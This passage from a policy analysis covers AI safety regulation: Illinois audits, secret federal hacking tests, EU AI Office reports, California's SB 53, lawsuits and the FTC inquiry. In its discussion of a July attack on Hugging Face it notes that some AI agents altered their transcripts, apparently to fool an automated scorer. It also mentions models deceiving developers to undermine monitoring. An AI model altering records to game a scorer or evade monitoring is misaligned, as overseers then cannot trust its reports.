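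Illinois requires an audit of the company rather than a test of the model. It was the first state to require such an audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, an auditor must check each year whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own framework. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

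The auditor can read everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, and could discover that the company skipped a test its framework required. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audit measures companies against their own standards. A developer that promised little could therefore pass easily.

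Illinois officials are guaranteed only a redacted copy of the audit report, so the private auditor may know more about the company than the state does. If the redactions hid something important, officials would have to notice the omission and challenge it.

New York passed a similar audit requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that California also left third-party audits out of its final law, although an expert group convened by the governor had recommended them.

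### Federal tests of hacking ability

Under the federal framework, officials rather than the developer choose the tests. This removes one conflict of interest, since the government doesn't profit from a release. But officials began with tests of hacking ability, so a model could do well on every federal test and still help someone make a biological weapon or deceive its users.

Hacking is a reasonable place to start, because evaluators can usually tell whether an attack has worked and a government has its own networks to defend. Stanciuc reports that the framework follows an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June. The order called for the government to get access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The choice of hacking was not a reaction to the attack on Hugging Face in July.

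The public knows little about the tests. In November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Without knowing the measures and pass marks, readers would learn almost nothing from a statement that a model has "completed federal testing". A company's system card, though flawed, usually contains some scores.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell how voluntary the tests are. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, even though the order disclaims any licensing requirement. It has two main pieces of evidence:

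- On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.
- OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies, because a developer that has seen a rival lose access to its market for almost three weeks will think carefully before refusing a "voluntary" test. But Anthropic's case came before the White House had completed the framework. It shows that officials were willing to block a model, not that they use the tests to decide which ones.

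If the framework does work as a licence, it lacks some of the usual protections. Applicants for an ordinary licence can generally find out the standard and appeal against a refusal. A company that doesn't know the standard can't easily prepare for it, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it more leniently to firms they like.

Federal secrecy could also affect what California receives. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a confidentiality clause in such a contract might override the duty to publish a result.

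### What stays with governments

The gap between what regulators receive and what the public can see is widest in the EU. Signatories must send the AI Office a report with all results relevant to understanding the model's risks. For each test, they must explain how they ran and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how the model's scores compare with people's. They must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, and the AI Office can ask for more.

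These are largely the details that Reed and colleagues found missing from company reports. The random samples could be especially useful because an official reading them might notice cheating or low-effort answers that a score can miss.

The company publishes a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. It can remove sensitive commercial information from this summary, but it cannot redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it to.

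In the American states, the gap between what regulators receive and what the public can see is largest for models that companies use only internally. California's SB 53 requires a public report only when a company deploys a model, so OpenAI did not have to publish one for GPT-6.1 Astra after cancelling its release. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risks of using such a model internally, it would have to send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to the California Legislature's analysis, but amendments made them confidential.

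All three states exempt these summaries and critical incident reports from public-records laws. California will publish a yearly report on incidents from January 2027, but it will anonymise and combine the information. With so few large developers, the report may not be very informative. If it recorded four incidents, readers would not know whether four companies had one each or one company had all four.

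When results go only to officials, fewer people can find mistakes in them. METR could criticise Anthropic's staff survey, and Stein-Perlman could question OpenAI's conclusion about o3, only because they had seen the evidence. Officials may not have time to check results as closely. In a statement published with the Code, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

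The public also cannot judge the regulator. If the AI Office accepted a weak safeguard after a private discussion with the developer, outsiders could not tell whether it had good reasons or had given in to pressure. Hospitals, schools and other customers would have to choose between models without knowing what the regulator had learned.

There is a strong case for keeping some of this material secret, since details can help attackers. When California's lawmakers exempted these records, they found that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, since an engineer can admit to a regulator that a safeguard is failing without alerting attackers.

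Security rarely justifies hiding a test's existence or outcome. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a developer that redacts a document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as security allows, and to keep the original for five years. But a developer that writes a short summary can leave a result out without redacting anything, so the rule doesn't require it to disclose the omission.

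As one remedy, the regulator could state whether a developer's public summary is consistent with the full report. This would give readers a reason beyond the company's word to trust the summary, without revealing dangerous details.

### Complaints, lawsuits and inquiries

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a campaign group, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a model with that rating acting against the company's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI disputed this, reading the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods.

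This remains an allegation, and the Midas Project can't take it to court under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can sue. The dispute shows why vague wording helps a developer. Both sides relied on the same document, which OpenAI wrote, and a court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised before deciding whether it had kept the promise.

California went to court on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards at OpenAI. METR's investigation supports some of the underlying facts, but METR did not determine whether the safeguards were legally inadequate. No court has yet tested the state's claims.

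SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack if it was a "critical safety incident", but it isn't clear that it was. Three of the four definitions require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine monitoring or controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Some agents altered their transcripts, but apparently to fool an automated scorer. A state that wants to learn about near misses should probably make clear whether such cases must be reported.

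The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is relying on older powers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing.

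The FTC's inquiry could still matter for system cards, because the agency can act against deceptive business practices. If a company told customers that its filters blocked nearly all dangerous requests while its own tests showed otherwise, the agency might have a case. A vague claim, such as that safeguards are "robust", would be harder to challenge. Anthropic has warned that the probe could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

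The European Commission prefers to begin with private conversations. It calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its stronger powers where these are not enough. Under those powers, the AI Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and the Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model.

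Dialogue leaves little public record, though it may fix a problem faster than a lawsuit and suits a field in which both sides are still learning. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that, after the July attack, a European association of small technology firms complained that Europe's response had been "silence". The AI Office may have been asking OpenAI hard questions in private, but the association had no way to know.

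### "Trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report that Scott Singer and twelve co-authors wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sets out the best case for California's approach. Its argument has four steps:

1. Lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may lock in ineffective rules, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.
2. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state should let them design their own safety practices and make them disclose the evidence behind these.
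3. Government bodies should verify what the companies disclose.
4. Lawmakers can then use the evidence to write better rules.

One co-author has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. These organisations have a stake in the outcome, which is a reason to examine the argument closely, though people with experience of companies and regulators are also well placed to make it.

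The argument holds only if companies can design their own disclosures and still produce evidence good enough for later rules, and whether they can depends on the rule.

Lawmakers already have quite good evidence for writing rules about reporting. They can see from published model cards that companies leave out human baselines or don't repeat tests on stronger versions of a model. They could require both the baselines and the repeat tests without knowing how dangerous any model is.

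The evidence is much weaker for a rule that sets a pass mark, because scores depend on how hard a developer tests. A law that required extra safeguards for hacking scores above 50% would burden a developer that tested Larch properly, but not one that gave the model a single attempt and no tools. Other companies would learn to test less thoroughly. More disclosure of the same kind would not solve this, because scores from such different tests don't measure the same thing.

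Company reports are also a poor guide to which risks need regulation. They cover the dangers the companies' frameworks already list, and Stelling and colleagues found almost no commitments to look for unknown ones. Incident reports could partly fill this gap, since accidents can reveal dangers nobody thought to test for, but the states' definitions of an incident exclude most near misses.

Verification could correct many of these faults, but SB 53 provides little of it. The law gives officials no power to test a model or demand full results, although the Attorney General could seek evidence in a lawsuit. For now, the state mostly has to trust what developers report. Singer and his co-authors acknowledge that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

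Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects more broadly in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient". The group is right that disclosing a risk does not reduce it. SB 53 goes slightly further than transparency by requiring a company to follow the framework it publishes, but it doesn't require the framework to be adequate.

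The Carnegie report makes a good case for starting with disclosure. If a law had required particular tests in September 2025, models would probably have saturated several of them by now. Disclosure also gives critics company reports to examine, and false statements in those reports now carry a penalty.

The evidence could become much more useful if developers had to report results from a few common tests, each covering a different risk, alongside the tests they choose themselves. Every large developer would run the common tests with the same tools and number of attempts, and would report the scores even if it considered the tests too easy. Officials could replace these tests every year or so and keep dangerous questions secret. Illinois has taken a small step in this direction by requiring machine-readable summaries, which will make companies easier to compare, but the summaries will still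 describe different tests.

Timing is another problem with gathering evidence first and regulating later. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's audits begin a year after that. If companies keep to the ten-week interval between Anthropic's last two Mythos releases, they could release five or six more generations before the Illinois audits begin.
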